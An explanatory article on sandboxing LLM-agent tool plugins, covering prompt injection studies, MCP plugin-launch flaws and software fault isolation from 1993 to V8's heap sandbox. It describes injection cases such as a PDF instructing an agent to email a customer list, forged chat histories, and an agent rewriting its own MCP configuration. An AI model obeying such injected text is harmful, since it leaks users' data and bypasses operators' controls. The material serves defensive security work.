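# Sandboxing third-party tool plugins for LLM agents against adversarial input

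## What is a tool plugin, and how can injected text steer it?

A tool plugin is a program that an agent built on a large language model (LLM) can call to read data or take actions, such as searching a mailbox or converting a document. Third parties write many of these plugins, and people often install them without reading the code. The same agents also read web pages, emails and attachments, which can come from anyone. Sandboxing a plugin means running it in an environment that restricts what it can access, to limit the damage if it misbehaves.

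Engineers can build that environment in software alone, by checking or rewriting the plugin's code so that it cannot reach memory outside its own region. They can also use the processor to isolate programs or whole virtual machines, or use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and grant the right to use it. Software-only isolation has a reputation as a defence against accidents, such as a stray memory write in a non-malicious program. An attacker who chooses the plugin's input carefully is harder to defend against. How much harder depends on what the attacker controls at the start, which depends on how an agent reads its input.

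### The agent's loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the developer Simon Willison's definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper traces this loop through agents that resemble OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine.

The agent waits for an event, such as a message from the user or a scheduled trigger. Its runtime, the ordinary software around the model, then gathers notes from earlier sessions, the user's preferences and a description of every available tool. It uses these to write a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and puts the prompt at the start of a message list that also contains the user's request. The model reads the whole list and produces an output. If that output is a tool call, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments,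 runs the tool and appends the result to the list. The model then reads the list again, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit on steps.

At each turn, the model reads the message list and produces an output that calls a tool. The runtime then appends the output and the tool's result to the list. Every result is therefore part of the input to every later choice, including choices about unrelated tools.

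Suppose a company runs such an agent on its support desk with two plugins. One converts the PDFs that customers attach into plain text, and the other sends email. When a PDF arrives, the model calls the converter, and the text comes back into the list. The model then decides, based on text a customer wrote, whether to call the email plugin and what to write. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context in this way.

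### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in data that a model reads and then follows as if it were an instruction. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) classes it as an injection attack, an old type of attack that arises wherever commands and data share a channel. An attacker can inject text directly, by typing it into the conversation, or indirectly, by leaving it in a source that the model later reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or a document like the customer's PDF.

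Model providers try to supply the missing separation with labels. Each message carries a role (system, user, assistant or tool), and the model is trained to give system messages the most authority and tool results the least. Researchers call this the instruction hierarchy. It makes models more resistant to injected text, but it is still a trained tendency that can fail, and it helps only if the application labels messages correctly.

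Many applications do not. Kaya and colleagues studied 17 products that add a chatbot to a website, in use on more than 10,000 sites. They also call these products plugins, but each one connects a site to a commercial model, so it acts as the runtime rather than as a tool. Eight of the 17, running on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it, so visitors could forge earlier messages. Seven of those eight accepted forged messages even in the system role, which has the most authority. Fifteen of the products could automatically gather text from the host site, and they did not distinguish the owner's words from a customer's review. Seven inserted the gathered text under the system role. After the researchers disclosed the problems, the maker of the most widely used product fixed the forged-history flaw.

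The researchers then checked how far this mattered on live sites by examining 100 online shops that used the same product. Customers could post reviews or comments at 41 of them, and 36 showed the posts on product pages. When asked about a complaint, 13 chatbots repeated details from customers' reviews. The researchers planted nothing on real sites, so this result shows only that customers' posts can reach the chatbots. The count of 13 is probably low, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers.

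In their controlled experiments, injected prompts led the chatbot to perform tasks outside its remit, such as writing code, in 25 to 100 per cent of cases when role labels were broken, compared with 0 to 25 per cent when they were intact. A strictly worded system prompt could block these diversions, but it gave only limited protection against the attack that matters most to anyone who runs tool plugins, in which injected prompts get the model to call a tool with arguments the attacker has chosen.

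### How a plugin gets onto the machine, and who must secure it

What an attacker gains by steering a tool call depends on the rights of the program that receives it. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. In MCP terms, the plugin is a "server", even when it runs on the same laptop as the agent, and the agent's side is the "client". A remote server runs on its operator's machine and exchanges messages with the client over the network. A local server is a program that the user downloads. The client starts it as a subprocess, using a command stored in a configuration, and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output ("stdio").

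By default, the subprocess has the same rights as the client, which usually has the same rights as the user. A converter that needs to read only one PDF at a time can then open every document and private key that the user can open. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning rights a program has because of who runs it, not because someone granted them for the task.

OpenClaw-style agents also install skills. A skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal with the available tools, and the model chooses which tools to call at run time. A skill package can also include programs, so installing one may add third-party code as well as instructions.

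The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command and obtain approval before running it. It recommends, but does not require, that these clients run the server in a sandbox with minimal default privileges.

A dispute over that division of labour became public in April 2026 with *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report by OX Security, which sells code-security tools. The report concerns how MCP's official software libraries launch plugins. They run a command from a configuration that is supposed to start the plugin. If the command starts something else, the library returns an error, but only after the command has run. This is harmless if the developer has fixed the command in advance, but if an application lets outsiders fill in the configuration, they can run their own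 commands on the application's machine.

OX demonstrated the problem on six live commercial platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable. That upper estimate calls for caution because OX's technical account distinguishes the intended use of the launch function from the unsafe one, so including the library does not by itself make a program vulnerable.

OX Security asked for a change in the libraries themselves, suggesting that developers either list the permitted commands in advance or set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands are dangerous. Anthropic declined and described the behaviour as expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's statement to OX that this is not a valid vulnerability because the user must explicitly permit the change to the configuration file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw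 in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports that, according to OX, Anthropic also called the launch model a secure default and left developers to sanitize inputs. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that LangChain, which makes software for building agents, likewise holds application authors responsible, while vendors of code editors want users to judge which workspaces to trust. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of whom are not security specialists, cannot each be expected to find and fix the same flaw.

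Anthropic is right that a function built to start programs will also start malicious ones, and filtering the commands is unreliable. Flowise, a platform for building agents, had already restricted the commands it would accept, but OX bypassed the restriction by using a permitted program that can launch others. The weaker version of OX's remedy, a list of approved program names, would leave the same gap, but a list of approved complete commands, including their arguments, would close it.

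The argument that the user gave permission is harder to defend, because it assumes that whoever approves the command owns the machine, which may be false on a hosted service. LangFlow, an agent-building tool owned by IBM, accepted configurations from visitors who had not logged in. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, the agent could write to its own MCP configuration, so injected text could add an entry that the editor then launched without any action by the user. OX considered several other editors vulnerable too, but attacks on those required some user interaction, so a confirmation step evidently helps where it exists.

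Neither remedy limits what a plugin can do once it is running. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server can run arbitrary code because the client has started it, and that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" (the SDK is the official library). The maintainers assign isolation to whoever deploys the plugin. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), an engineer who builds such systems, argues that the protocol's largest revision so far, released on July 28, 2026, shifts enforcement further from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

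### Hostile, hijacked and misused plugins

A hostile plugin is one written to do harm. Pirch and colleagues report that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills for OpenClaw in February 2026. Registries appear to be a weak filter, since nine of the eleven MCP registries that OX tried accepted a malicious test submission.

A hijacked plugin was written in good faith but has a bug that lets an attacker's input take control of its execution. The attacker's code then runs with the plugin's rights, so for containment the plugin is no different from one that was malicious from the start.

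A misused plugin is honest too, and it works as designed. The trouble lies in its arguments, which a misled model chose.

Two PDFs sent to the support desk show the difference. The first is malformed. Suppose the converter uses a length stated in the file without checking it, and so writes past the end of a block of memory. An attacker who knows about this bug may be able to build a file that exploits it to take control of the converter. The model was right to call the converter on a customer's attachment, and the harm happens before the model reads any of the contents.

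The other PDF is well formed but contains an instruction for the agent to email a file, perhaps the customer list, to an outside address. The converter correctly copies the instruction into its output. If the model follows it, the runtime passes the email plugin a valid address and attachment, and the plugin sends the email, with every program working as its author intended.

Injected text is enough for the second attack because misuse requires only that the model choose a harmful call, and the shared message list lets the attacker influence that choice. Injected text alone can't hijack a program, because a correct program treats a sentence as data, even one phrased as a command, so the converter won't carry it out. Hijacking requires an input that the program mishandles in a way that gives the attacker control. Injected text can help deliver such an input, since a misled model may fetch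 a crafted file or pass along a crafted argument, but only if the program already contains the bug.

Misuse and hijacking can overlap. A hijacked converter can return any text the attacker chooses, and that text may lead the model to misuse the email plugin. In the Windsurf attack, injected text led the agent to misuse its ability to edit files, which resulted in a new program running on the victim's machine. For a plugin designed to execute code, the distinction matters much less in practice. Some of the chatbot products in the study by Kaya and colleagues allow custom tools that run code on the website's server, and a model that passes attacker-written code to such a tool gives the attacker much the same control that a bug would.

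### Sandboxes and what they rest on

A sandbox restricts the memory, files, network connections and system services that a program can use, whatever code the program runs. An escape is any way for code inside the sandbox to access something the sandbox should have blocked. The edge of the sandbox is a trust boundary, a line between parts of a system that should be trusted to different degrees. Some mechanism has to check whatever crosses it.

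The access-control mechanism needs to be out of the attacker's reach. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who gains control of the input-processing code therefore has the rights needed to bypass the access check.

A boundary's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must be correct for the boundary to hold. A container gives a process a restricted view of the system, but the process still shares the system's kernel with everything else. If the converter runs in a container, the kernel is therefore part of the base, and a suitable kernel bug can let the converter escape. Comparing kinds of sandbox largely means comparing the size of this base and how well its parts have withstood attacks.

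Whether the model belongs to the base depends on the rule. A sandbox can keep the converter away from the customer list even if the model follows every injected instruction it reads, provided the runtime gives the model no way to pass the list in. A rule against mailing that list to outsiders depends entirely on the model if it exists only as a line in the system prompt. Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the context can override such guidance. The threat list in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) also has separate entries for failures to tell input from instruction and failures in the design of trust boundaries and privileges.

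For the support desk, the malformed PDF is therefore most dangerous when the converter runs without a sandbox. If the converter runs as an ordinary local server, an attacker who takes it over gains the user's ambient authority, including access to files and the network. If a sandbox limits the converter to taking in one PDF and returning text, the attacker can reach very little, as long as the sandbox holds. A sandbox can't protect the email plugin in the same way, because the company installed that plugin to send messages. Blocking it from sending would make it useless, and allowing it to send will let the customer list out unless something else narrows the plugin's permissions or tracks where the instruction to send came from.

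## How does software fault isolation work, and whom was it built to stop?

Operating systems usually keep two programs apart by giving each its own address space, a set of memory addresses that the processor keeps private. Calls between programs are slow, because the processor has to enter the kernel, copy the arguments, switch address spaces and repeat the work on the way back. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues estimated that even a highly optimized call between address spaces often took two to three orders of magnitude longer than an ordinary procedure call.

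The four researchers, then at Berkeley, were thinking of programs that load extensions and call them constantly. Their test case was POSTGRES, a database that let users load their own C code to define new data types, such as polygons. They put the extension in the same address space as the database and altered its machine code so that it could not write or jump outside its own region. This technique is called software fault isolation (SFI), and the region is called a fault domain. The extension runs a little slower, but calls to it are much faster than they would be if it had a separate address space.

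### Forcing an address into range

A fault domain consists of two segments, one for the extension's code and one for its data. All the addresses in a segment share the same upper bits, which form the segment's identifier. The extension may jump only within its code segment and write only within its data segment. The segments are separate because an extension that could write to its own code could remove the checks.

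Many instructions are easy to check before the program runs because they contain a fixed address or jump a fixed distance. Instructions that take their address from a register, a storage slot inside the processor, are harder to check because the register's value isn't known until run time.

Suppose the data segment has 2^24 bytes (16 MiB) and starts at 0x05000000. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, so the last six digits of an address give the position within the segment, and the first two, 05, are the segment identifier. The extension tries to write to 0x07123456.

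One remedy, segment matching, adds code just before the write. This code shifts the address right by 24 bits, which leaves 0x07, and compares that with 0x05. The two differ, so control passes to an error routine. The check took four instructions on a typical processor of the period, and it lets a developer see exactly which instruction went wrong.

The cheaper remedy is sandboxing, a word that Wahbe and colleagues used in a narrow sense. It compares nothing and simply forces the address into range. One instruction clears the identifier, and another sets it to the right value:

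    0x07123456 AND 0x00FFFFFF = 0x00123456
    0x00123456 OR  0x05000000 = 0x05123456

The write then goes to 0x05123456, in the extension's own data. It may corrupt something there, but it can't change the database. An address already in range comes out unchanged, so a correct program behaves as before.

Sandboxing raises no alarm, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know when a plugin is under attack. But McCamant and Morrisett also chose sandboxing when they built the SFI tool for Intel's x86 processors described in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*. In their earlier tests, stopping the program at each bad address had added a further 12 per cent to the running time on average.

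Instructions often add a small constant to a register to get the final address, which could push a confined address just past the end of the segment. Wahbe and colleagues therefore left unmapped pages, called guard zones, on both sides of the segment, so that any access there makes the processor raise a fault. Even the original technique relied on this hardware memory protection, and SFI is "software-only" in the sense that it doesn't rely on the hardware boundary between address spaces to separate the extension from its host.

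### Why jumps need confining too

A check protects a write only if an extension can't skip the check by jumping straight to the write instruction. A tool can inspect jumps to fixed targets in advance, but programs also need jumps whose target is held in a register, for instance to return from a procedure.

Wahbe and colleagues solved this by reserving a few registers that only the inserted code may change. Every hard-to-check write takes its address from one of them. If the extension jumps directly to the write, the register still holds the last address the inserted code put there, which lies inside the data segment. A jump that lands between the AND and the OR is also harmless, because the register already has the right upper bits. Sandboxing needs five such registers out of 32, and withholding them from the compiler slowed programs by an average of 0.4 per cent.

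The problem is worse on x86 processors because their instructions vary in length. A jump into the middle of an instruction can make the processor decode the remaining bytes as a different, unchecked instruction. McCamant and Morrisett's tool pads the code so that no instruction crosses a 16-byte boundary, and it clears the lowest four bits of every jump target held in a register. A jump can then land only at the start of a 16-byte chunk. Each check sits in the same chunk as the write it protects, so the program can't run the write without the check.

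The host doesn't have to trust the compiler that inserted the checks, because a verifier reads the finished machine code when the host loads it. In the 1993 design, the verifier checks that each stretch of code that changes a reserved register leaves a valid address in it by the end. Because no program can decide for every piece of code whether it will ever write out of bounds, the verifier accepts only code in a form it can analyse, and it may reject some harmless programs. McCamant and Morrisett stress that checking the finished code keeps the trusted computing base down to about a thousand lines, compared with hundreds of thousands for the tools that produce the code.

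Wahbe and colleagues also let an extension call its host through a jump table in read-only memory, in which each entry leads to one approved entry point outside the domain. Trusted code there copies the arguments, saves the registers and switches to a different stack. The extension can't make system calls itself, so it has to send each request to a trusted component, which checks whether it is safe. The host can also use a timer to interrupt an extension that never returns.

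### Native Client and code from any website

*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's use of SFI in web browsers. The system let a web page supply compiled x86 code, which the browser ran without asking the user for permission. The verifier had fewer than 600 C statements, so it was short enough for a person to review. It required code in 32-byte blocks and rejected any instruction that would call the operating system directly. A module obtained services by jumping to a "trampoline", a short piece of trusted code that handed control to the runtime.

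This first version used segment registers, an older hardware feature of 32-bit x86 chips, to confine reads and writes with almost no overhead. *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, by Sehr, Muth and colleagues, describes moving the system to ARM and 64-bit x86, where that feature was unavailable. The new versions went back to adjusting addresses in software and confined only writes and jumps. Modules could therefore read outside their region, which the researchers accepted because each module ran in a separate process from the browser, away from the browser's cookies and other secrets.

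That exception would be dangerous in an agent that loads plugins into its own process. A hijacked PDF converter that could read anything in that process might find the agent's credentials or another customer's messages and return them as "converted text". A developer using SFI for plugins therefore needs a version that confines reads, or must also run the plugins in a separate process.

Native Client also had an outer sandbox, which filtered system calls at the process boundary in case the inner one failed. The designers meant the system for pure computation and called it unsuitable for modules that need to start processes, open files directly or use the network freely. That makes it a good fit for a PDF converter but not for an email plugin, which needs the network.

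### WebAssembly's memory and function calls

WebAssembly (Wasm) reaches a similar result in a different way. It is a portable code format, which a runtime translates into machine code for the processor it is running on. A Wasm module refers to memory by a 32-bit index into its own block, and the runtime adds the index to the block's starting address, so the module never handles a real memory address.

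A memory instruction can also contain a fixed offset of up to 32 bits. The index and the offset are each less than 2^32, so their sum is less than 2^33, and every access begins within 8 GiB of the start of the block. The runtime could compare each address with the size of the module's memory, but these explicit checks make code run 1.2 to 1.8 times slower, according to the documentation of Wasmtime, a runtime that other programs can embed.

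On 64-bit machines, the runtime can avoid most of these checks by reserving the whole 8 GiB range of addresses and making only the module's actual memory accessible. The rest consists of guard pages, which take up addresses but no physical memory. Accessing a guard page causes a processor fault, and the runtime then stops the module. According to *fast webassembly memory* (Grunert, 2023), the engines in Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use this method. It doesn't work for Wasm's newer 64-bit memories, whose possible range is too large to reserve. Runtimes go back to software checks for those (Döllerer and Engelke, 2024).

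Wasm also has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address. A direct call names a function in the module. An indirect call picks an entry from a table, and the runtime checks that the entry exists and that the function has the expected type. Wasmtime keeps return addresses in memory that the module can't access, which defeats the classic attack in which an oversized input overwrites a return address on the stack.

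A module can't make system calls either. It can call only its own functions and those the host supplies as imports when loading it. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the module can't open files.

A Wasm runtime has a larger trusted computing base than an SFI verifier. The verifier inspects the machine code that will run, whereas the runtime validates portable code and then translates it. A mistake in the translation can break the isolation boundary even if the validation was correct. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, give this as one of the reasons for working on machine code instead.

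### RLBox and the data that comes back

A library whose memory accesses are confined can still return false results. For example, a hijacked font library could return a length of a million bytes for a buffer that holds a thousand. If the browser uses that length without checking it, the browser itself will read past the end of the buffer, even though the library never escaped the sandbox.

Mozilla addresses this in Firefox with RLBox, a C++ framework for isolating third-party libraries. RLBox gives every value from the library a "tainted" type. The compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value as if it were an ordinary one, so the programmer has to write a check first, for instance that a length fits the buffer. Without the type, a programmer would have to remember the check everywhere data crosses the boundary, and an attacker could exploit a single missed check.

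An agent's runtime should treat a converter's output the same way. It can check that the output is valid text of a reasonable length, but this can't remove an injected instruction to the model, because that instruction is valid text too.

### Lightweight Fault Isolation

Yedidia's *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (LFI) revisits the 1993 approach for 64-bit ARM processors because cloud services need to run strangers' code with little delay. Each LFI sandbox is a 4 GiB region that starts at a multiple of 4 GiB, so the upper 32 bits of an address identify the sandbox and the lower 32 bits give the position within it.

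One reserved register always holds the sandbox's starting address. Apart from a few exceptions such as the stack pointer, the program can access memory only through a second reserved register. A single ARM instruction fills that second register by combining the upper half of the starting address with the lower half of the address the program supplies. This instruction replaces the AND and the OR in the 1993 design, and it is used for reads as well as writes.

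Sotoudeh and Yedidia explain that this makes the verifier very simple. It is a list of instructions that a program may contain in any order. Native Client's verifier, by contrast, had to recognise pairs of instructions that were safe only together. This simplicity also let the researchers prove properties of the verifier by checking each permitted instruction separately. Their proof doesn't cover the LFI runtime, which handles a module's requests for services, so an error there could still let a module do something forbidden.

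Sotoudeh and Yedidia say LFI has very low overhead. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, has begun to support it, starting with 64-bit ARM.

### What the protection costs

The researchers measured their systems on different processors and benchmarks over nearly two decades, so the figures below show the general scale of the overhead but can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Does it confine reads? | Reported slowdown |
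|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues, MIPS processor | No | 4.3% on average |
| The same, with reads included | Yes | 21.8% on average |
| McCamant and Morrisett, 32-bit x86 | No | 21% on average |
| Yee and colleagues, 32-bit x86 | Yes, with hardware segments | About 5% on average |
| Sehr and colleagues, ARM | No | Under 5% on average |
| Sehr and colleagues, 64-bit x86 | No | Under 7% on average |
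| Wasmtime, explicit bounds checks only | Yes | 1.2 to 1.8 times slower |

McCamant and Morrisett traced most of their 21 per cent slowdown to padding, which adds instructions and pushes useful code out of the processor's cache. Sehr and colleagues suspected that earlier x86 tools had padded more than necessary and used slow instructions.

Whether SFI saves time overall depends on how often the host and the extension call each other. Wahbe and colleagues expressed the saving over separate processes as

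    saving = (1 − r) × t_c − h × t_d

Here t_c is the share of time the program would spend crossing between address spaces, t_d is the share it spends in the extension, h is the extension's slowdown under SFI, and r is the time an SFI crossing takes divided by the time a crossing between processes takes. On the researchers' MIPS machine, an SFI crossing took as little as 1.1 microseconds, compared with 205 for a message between processes, so r was about 0.005. With h at 0.043 and nearly all the time spent in the extension, SFI is faster than separate processes once crossings would take up more than about 4.3 per cent of the time. The POSTGRES queries were well above that threshold because each made between 60,000 and 1.4 million calls. SFI slowed them by 1.7 to 5.7 per cent, and the researchers estimated that separate processes would have slowed them by 19 to 39 per cent.

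If the support desk's converter gets one call per PDF and works for a second, the crossing would take about 0.02 per cent of the time on the same 1993 machine, far too little for SFI to be faster than a separate process. The original argument from speed hardly applies to agents, which call a tool and then wait for a model to read the result.

Yee and colleagues argue that the inner sandbox can provide better security than a process boundary. Code in an ordinary process can make any system call the kernel allows, and the kernel may have bugs that an attacker can exploit. The inner sandbox denies the module access to the whole system call interface.

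### Accidents and adversaries

The 1993 paper gives some support to the belief that SFI was made for accidents. Wahbe and colleagues open with the reliability of programs that load extensions. One of their examples is Quark XPress, a desktop publishing program whose third-party add-ons could corrupt its internal data, so customers blamed Quark for other companies' bugs. The paper's main design also does not restrict reads, which makes sense against accidents because a stray read seldom damages anything. Wahbe and colleagues mention that the same techniques can block reads with more overhead, and they call that version "full security".

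But the paper consistently calls the extension "distrusted", and some of the design would be excessive for honest mistakes. The design reserves registers because code in the extension "may arrange to jump directly" to a write and bypass its check. An honest compiler wouldn't produce such a jump, although a bug might cause a wild jump that lands there. The verifier is also most useful when the host can't trust whoever compiled the code.

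Later papers clearly treat the sandboxed program as a possible adversary. Two of the original four researchers soon applied SFI to programs that browsers download from the web. *Omniware*, by Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, requires the browser to control everything such a program can access, and the host's functions to check their arguments so that the program can't use them to get around its restrictions. The benchmark programs ran about 6 per cent slower than ordinary compiled code.

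McCamant and Morrisett name two sources of danger: a malicious author (the hostile plugin) and buggy code that an attacker subverts with chosen input (the hijacked plugin). One of their test applications resembles the PDF converter. It is an archive format in which each file carries its own decompression program, which the user's computer must run to open the file. Yee and colleagues assume that a module may contain arbitrary code, pass invalid arguments to every service and try to exploit race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events. Tan's survey of the field, *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, describes the purpose of SFI as isolating an "untrusted component".

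A sandbox that checks 99.9 per cent of writes may stop nearly every accident yet offer no protection against a hostile author. Suppose the verifier overlooks one rare form of write instruction. A converter written in good faith might run for years without ever using that instruction on a bad address. A hostile author needs to find the gap only once, and can search for it at leisure on a private copy of the verifier.

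Programs constantly make small changes to the stack pointer, the register that marks the end of their working memory, and checking every change would be slow. Some early SFI tools for x86 left it to the compiler to keep the pointer within bounds. McCamant and Morrisett showed that a program could move it almost anywhere by making many small changes without accessing memory, which would have triggered a fault. Ordinary programs have no reason to do this, so testing with them would be unlikely to reveal the problem. McCamant and Morrisett's own tool limits the number of small changes between checks and requires a check before any jump.

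A claim of safety against an adversary must therefore cover every program that the verifier accepts, including programs that nobody would write by accident. SFI designers have made such claims since 1993, though implementations may not satisfy them. The claims also cover only the specified behavior of instructions. Taram, Rudek and colleagues, who propose extra hardware for in-process isolation, list Spectre attacks among the weaknesses of SFI. These attacks exploit the way a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early, sometimes past a check that would have stopped them.

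An attacker has less control over a hijacked plugin than over a hostile one. The author of a hostile plugin chooses all the machine code that the verifier checks. Someone who attacks a benign converter through a PDF can only reuse the code already there, because the converter can't write to its code segment. An SFI system that withstands hostile authors should therefore also contain hijacked plugins, provided its interface to the host is equally strict in both cases.

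### What SFI promises once a plugin is hijacked

Abate, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues (2018), in *When Good Components Go Bad*, formally model programs whose components start out uncompromised and may later fall under an attacker's control. Each component has an interface that lists what it may call. A component keeps all its guarantees until it does something that the programming language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. From then on, they assume that an attacker controls the component completely and can use all its privileges.

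Earlier models treated any component with an exploitable bug as compromised from the start, so they provided almost no guarantees for large C programs, which almost always contain such bugs. In the newer model, a bug does no harm until someone triggers it, and the other components stay protected afterwards.

Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a small server. One component reads and parses requests, a second prepares and sends replies, and a third checks whether the data in a reply is valid. The programmer wants every reply to answer a request that really arrived and to contain only valid data. If a crafted request hijacks the parser, the attacker can invent requests, so the first property fails. The second still holds because the sending component has its replies checked. If the attacker hijacks the sending component instead, both properties fail. The programmer can use this analysis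 to decide which component to harden or split into smaller parts.

The same reasoning applies to the support desk if the converter runs under SFI. A malformed PDF may give an attacker full control of the converter, including the ability to call any function the host exposes to it, with any arguments. The attacker still can't write to the runtime's memory or make system calls, and if the system also confines reads, the attacker can't read the agent's credentials.

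SFI doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the converter's own code and data. The WebAssembly project acknowledges that an attacker may still be able to redirect a module's indirect calls to other functions in the same module. The attacker could also read anything left in the converter's memory, perhaps a previous customer's document. Starting a fresh instance for each PDF would remove that risk.

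Abate and colleagues describe two ways a compromised component can cause harm beyond its own boundary. It can trick another component into misusing its own rights, which is called a confused deputy attack, or it can send malformed data that exploits a bug in another component and takes control of it. A hijacked converter can do either, since the runtime and the model both read its output. SFI can limit how components communicate, but it can't ensure that the recipients handle what they receive safely.

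An agent with several plugins also needs to protect them from each other. Evans (2018), *Software Fault Isolation for Robust Compilation*, assumes that any component may be malicious and requires SFI to enforce three rules. A component may write only to its own data. It may jump only within its own code, except through approved exits. When a call to another component returns, execution must continue at the instruction after the call. The third rule stops a hijacked component from returning to another point in its caller, such as just past a security check. To enforce it, Evans keeps return addresses on a separate stack that only the code inserted by SFI can change. She and Abate's team tested their SFI implementations with randomly generated programs but had not proved them correct.

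### A plugin for running Python code

In June 2026, Simon Willison released a plugin that runs agent-written Python code inside Wasm. His main project, the database exploration tool Datasette, already supported plugins, but they ran with the application's full privileges. Willison (2026) says in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* that a buggy or malicious plugin could break everything or leak private data. He wanted a sandbox that was easy to install, limited memory and processor time, and allowed only the file and network access he approved.

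The plugin uses MicroPython, a small version of Python for devices with little memory. Willison compiled its interpreter into a 362-kilobyte Wasm file, which runs in Wasmtime. When a user asks Datasette's agent a question that calls for code, the model writes a short Python program and passes it to the plugin. The interpreter runs the program inside the Wasm module's memory and returns what it prints.

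Willison also wanted variables to persist between tool calls, but the interpreter normally stops after each program. He solved this by starting it in a separate thread, where it calls a host function to get more code and waits until the model sends some. Other host functions can give the Python code access to selected features of the application.

Wasmtime can limit memory directly. It limits processor time by giving each run an allowance of "fuel", which the program uses up as it executes, so an endless loop eventually stops. Willison set the allowance at 20 million units but wasn't confident this was the right amount.

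Willison also has doubts because an AI coding agent wrote most of the system, including 78 lines of C that connect the interpreter to the host's functions. He says he is no C programmer, though he read the code, had two models explain it and tested it heavily. He labelled the release an alpha and wouldn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. He also asked GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded when he wrote, but this is weak evidence of security because it covers only one model and one set of attempts.

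The C code runs inside the Wasm module, but a flaw in it could let an attacker skip the interpreter's checks and call the host functions with arguments that the Python layer would never have sent. The sandbox would still hold, but its safety would then depend on how carefully the host functions check their arguments. If those functions do anything sensitive, Willison is too optimistic in saying that a fatal flaw would at worst make the run fail with an error.

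For a plugin that only calculates and prints, with no access to files or the network, the remaining risk is mostly in Wasmtime and the small amount of host code around it. Willison hopes companies with professional security teams will adopt the same approach and publish their own versions.

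## How have software-only sandboxes fared when the code inside is hostile?

A plugin that runs in Wasm, as Willison's does, relies on the Wasm runtime and on the host code that handles its requests. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and maintainers attacked both and found serious flaws in each.

### V8's heap sandbox

V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome, other Chromium-based browsers, and Node.js. To make scripts faster, V8 compiles them as they run and omits safety checks that its analysis finds unnecessary. When the analysis is wrong, a malicious script can corrupt the engine's memory. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language wouldn't prevent this, because the fault is in the code V8 generates.

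Google's engineers therefore assumed that attackers would keep corrupting the heap, the area of memory that holds a script's objects, and put most of the heap in its own fault domain. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) describes this heap sandbox as arguably the most widely deployed form of software-based fault isolation (SFI).

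The sandbox is a reserved 1 TiB range of addresses. Objects inside it never contain raw pointers (full 64-bit addresses). An object refers to another in the sandbox by storing its 40-bit offset from the start of the range. Since 2^40 bytes is exactly 1 TiB, every offset an attacker could write lands inside the sandbox. An object refers to something sensitive outside, such as compiled code, by storing an index into a lookup table. The table holds the real address and is outside the sandbox, so an attacker can change the index but not the entry.

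This resembles the 1993 method of forcing an address into range, but V8's trusted code reads data that an attacker may have written much more often. It works on sandboxed objects whenever it sorts an array, prints a number or parses a block of text, whereas the database in the 1993 paper exchanged data with its extension only at a limited number of calls.

Under Google's rules for reporting flaws, the attacker can run any JavaScript or Wasm and can read and change all the memory in the sandbox, even from a second thread while trusted code is halfway through a task. A bug counts as a security problem if it lets the attacker corrupt memory outside the sandbox. Bugs that only allow reads outside it don't count, and Google usually leaves them unfixed. A similar sandbox that held plugins beside an agent's credentials would need a stricter rule.

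### Corrupting values as trusted code reads them

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzers for JavaScript engines normally generate scripts to find the bug that first gives an attacker control of the heap. Bars and colleagues built their tool, SbxBrk, to study what happens next, so it assumes the attacker already has that control.

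They changed the compilers that build V8, and the ones inside it, so that a short routine runs before any instruction that might read from the sandbox. If the address is inside, the routine alters the stored value before V8 reads it:

    v′ = v XOR m

Here v is the original value and m is a mask chosen by the fuzzer. A mask of zero leaves the value unchanged, and a mask with a single 1 flips one bit. The routine writes v′ back to memory, so later reads get the same altered value. Most of the changes are small, because V8's own checks tend to reject a wildly wrong value early. SbxBrk keeps the masks that make V8 run code it hadn't run before, and varies them further. When the researchers switched this feedback off, SbxBrk found no security bugs in the same amount of time.

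The build process also gives an idea of the boundary's size. In one build, the researchers counted 1,430,287 instructions that read memory. Their analysis ruled out about 48 per cent as never touching the sandbox, leaving 742,225 that might. Many of those probably never do, but the analysis couldn't identify which.

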